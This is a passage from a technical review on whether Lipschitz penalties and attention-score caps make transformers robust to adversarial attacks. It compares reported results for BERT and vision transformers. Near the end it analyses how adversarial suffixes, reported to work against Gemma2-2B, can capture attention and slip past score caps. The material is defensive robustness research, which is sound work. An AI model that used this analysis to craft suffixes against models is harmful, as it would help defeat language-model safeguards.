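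As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

### Robustness under attack

Newhouse and colleagues attacked only image classifiers without attention. They compared two small fully connected networks with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, both about 45% accurate on ordinary images. The network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy as the attacks grew stronger, which the general smoothness account predicts. But the networks were also trained with different optimizers, and the result doesn't show what a bound would do for a transformer.

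Yudin and colleagues tested the JaSMin penalty on ViT-B, an image transformer, using CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They attacked the model with PGD, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels, by at most 4/255 each. The first version of the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 13.1% to 18.9% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.1% to 88.8%. The second version raised accuracy under attack to 15.5% without lowering ordinary accuracy. Under AutoAttack, a stronger method, accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%, even though the maximum change per pixel was halved.

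The penalty also considerably lowered the local Lipschitz constant of the whole model. SpecFormer, an earlier method that penalizes large singular values in the attention matrices, hardly changed the average local constant and barely improved accuracy under PGD. This suggests that robustness depends more on the local constant at real inputs than on the size of the weights, though the comparison covers only two methods.

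The largest gains on text come from *ART*, by Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026). They calculate an upper limit on how strongly each number in an attention layer's output can respond to each number in its input, and add the sum of these limits to the training loss. They apply this penalty to BERT on two tasks, judging whether a film review is positive (IMDB) and whether a passage contains the answer to a question (QNLI).

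The researchers ran three attacks on 1,000 texts per task, and each attack could change up to 40% of a text's tokens. TextFooler swaps words for near-synonyms, BERT-Attack uses replacements that a language model generates, and TextBugger combines word swaps with misspellings.

| Task and model | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ordinary BERT | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
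| IMDB, with the penalty | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 78.3% |
| QNLI, ordinary BERT | 90.6% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 10.9% |
| QNLI, with the penalty | 90.7% | 64.5% | 43.4% | 42.3% |

Robustness appears to improve greatly with no loss of ordinary accuracy, but the researchers used standard attacks that they hadn't adapted to the penalty. A flatter model gives an attacker's search a weaker signal about which replacements to try, so the search can fail even if damaging replacements still exist. The IMDB figures also contain an unexplained discrepancy. When Bouri and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, ordinary accuracy was above 99% at eight of the nine settings, far higher than in the main results.

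In an image transformer, the penalty cut the sum of the limits in one attention layer from 833 to 0.04. If that figure is right, changing every input number by up to 1 would change the layer's outputs by at most 0.04 in total. Such a layer passes very little information from one part of the image to another. That may be acceptable for small pictures, and perhaps for film reviews, where single words often reveal the verdict. A chat model relies on attention to connect a question with its context, so a penalty this strong would probably damage it.

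Bouri and colleagues also compared image transformers that use other methods. These are the results for a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with each pixel changed by at most 8/255.

| Method | No attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 87.1% | 22.4% |
| *LipsFormer* | 71.1% | 4.2% |
| L2 self-attention | 79.7% | 13.4% |
| SpecFormer | 88.5% | 29.5% |
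| Penalty on attention sensitivity | 85.1% | 48.3% |

*LipsFormer* and L2 self-attention have provably finite Lipschitz constants, but they were less robust than the ordinary transformer in this comparison and in almost all the others, across three architectures and three image datasets. A finite constant is therefore not enough to make attention robust. These designs also had lower standard accuracy, which suggests smaller margins, and their outputs could still change sharply with the input. The results are therefore stronger evidence against these particular designs than against the general smoothness account.

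Both accounts predict that the penalty will help, because it makes attention less sensitive, so its success doesn't distinguish between them either. Applying an equally strong penalty to the feed-forward layers would be more informative, because only the general account predicts a similar benefit.

### Insertions and edit distance

All three text attacks alter existing words. A misspelling can split one word into more tokens, but none of the attacks adds a new string. Bouri and colleagues also report robustness radii, which supposedly guarantee that 93.8% of IMDB predictions cannot change if the embeddings move by up to 1.0. These radii apply only to texts of a fixed length. They are also estimates, because the calculation uses the gradient at the original input, while the proof requires the gradient at an unknown point between the original and altered inputs.

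One could apply such a guarantee to an adversarial suffix by comparing it with a meaningless filler string of the same length, which turns the insertion into a replacement. But each replaced token would then move by about 1.4, nearly 900 times the guaranteed radius of 0.0016 in the earlier example. Even if the guarantee covered that distance, it would only show that the suffix has the same effect as the filler.

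The edit-distance certificates of Abad Rocamora and colleagues cover insertions. The method suits their convolutional classifiers because an inserted vector enters only a few sliding windows, which limits its total effect on the layer's output. In attention, an inserted token can change the output at every position.

Limiting the scores would make a similar guarantee possible for attention. If all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, an inserted token's weights at the $n$ existing positions add up to less than $e^{2B}$. With token vectors in a ball of radius $R$, the changes in the outputs at those positions therefore add up to less than

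$$2R\,\lVert W_V\rVert\,e^{2B},$$

however long the text is. The factor $e^{2B}$ is 7.4 for $B=1$ but about 26 billion for $B=12$. This covers one layer whose existing vectors haven't changed. A certificate for a whole model would also have to follow those changes through the later layers.

### Score limits in large models

Some large models already limit their attention scores, because very high scores can make training unstable. One method, QK norm, rescales queries and keys to a fixed length. If both have 64 entries with a root mean square of 1, no score can exceed 8 unless the model also learns a multiplier. Softcapping passes the scores through a scaled tanh. MuonClip, which Newhouse and colleagues cite, was used to train the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2. It limits the query and key matrices when scores are at risk of growing too large.

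How much protection a limit gives depends on its size and on the context length.

| Largest score $B$ | Tokens one insertion can outweigh if they score 0 | If they score $-B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 148 | 22,000 |
| 8 | 2,980 | 8.9 million |
| 12 | 163,000 | 26 billion |
| 50 | $5\times10^{21}$ | $3\times10^{43}$ |

The Gemma 2 models cap their attention scores at 50, yet Ben-Tov and colleagues found hundreds of working suffixes on one of them, Gemma2-2B. A cap alone therefore doesn't stop such attacks. But a cap of 50 still allows capture at any realistic length, so their success doesn't show how a tight cap would perform.

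With a cap of 1, even twenty inserted tokens could take at most 13% of the attention from 1,000 existing ones. But no head could then pick out a single important word in a long text. Chiang and Cholak's transformers needed scores that grow with the logarithm of the text's length to do that. A practical cap would have to be high enough for useful words to stand out, and an attacker's tokens could then score just as high.
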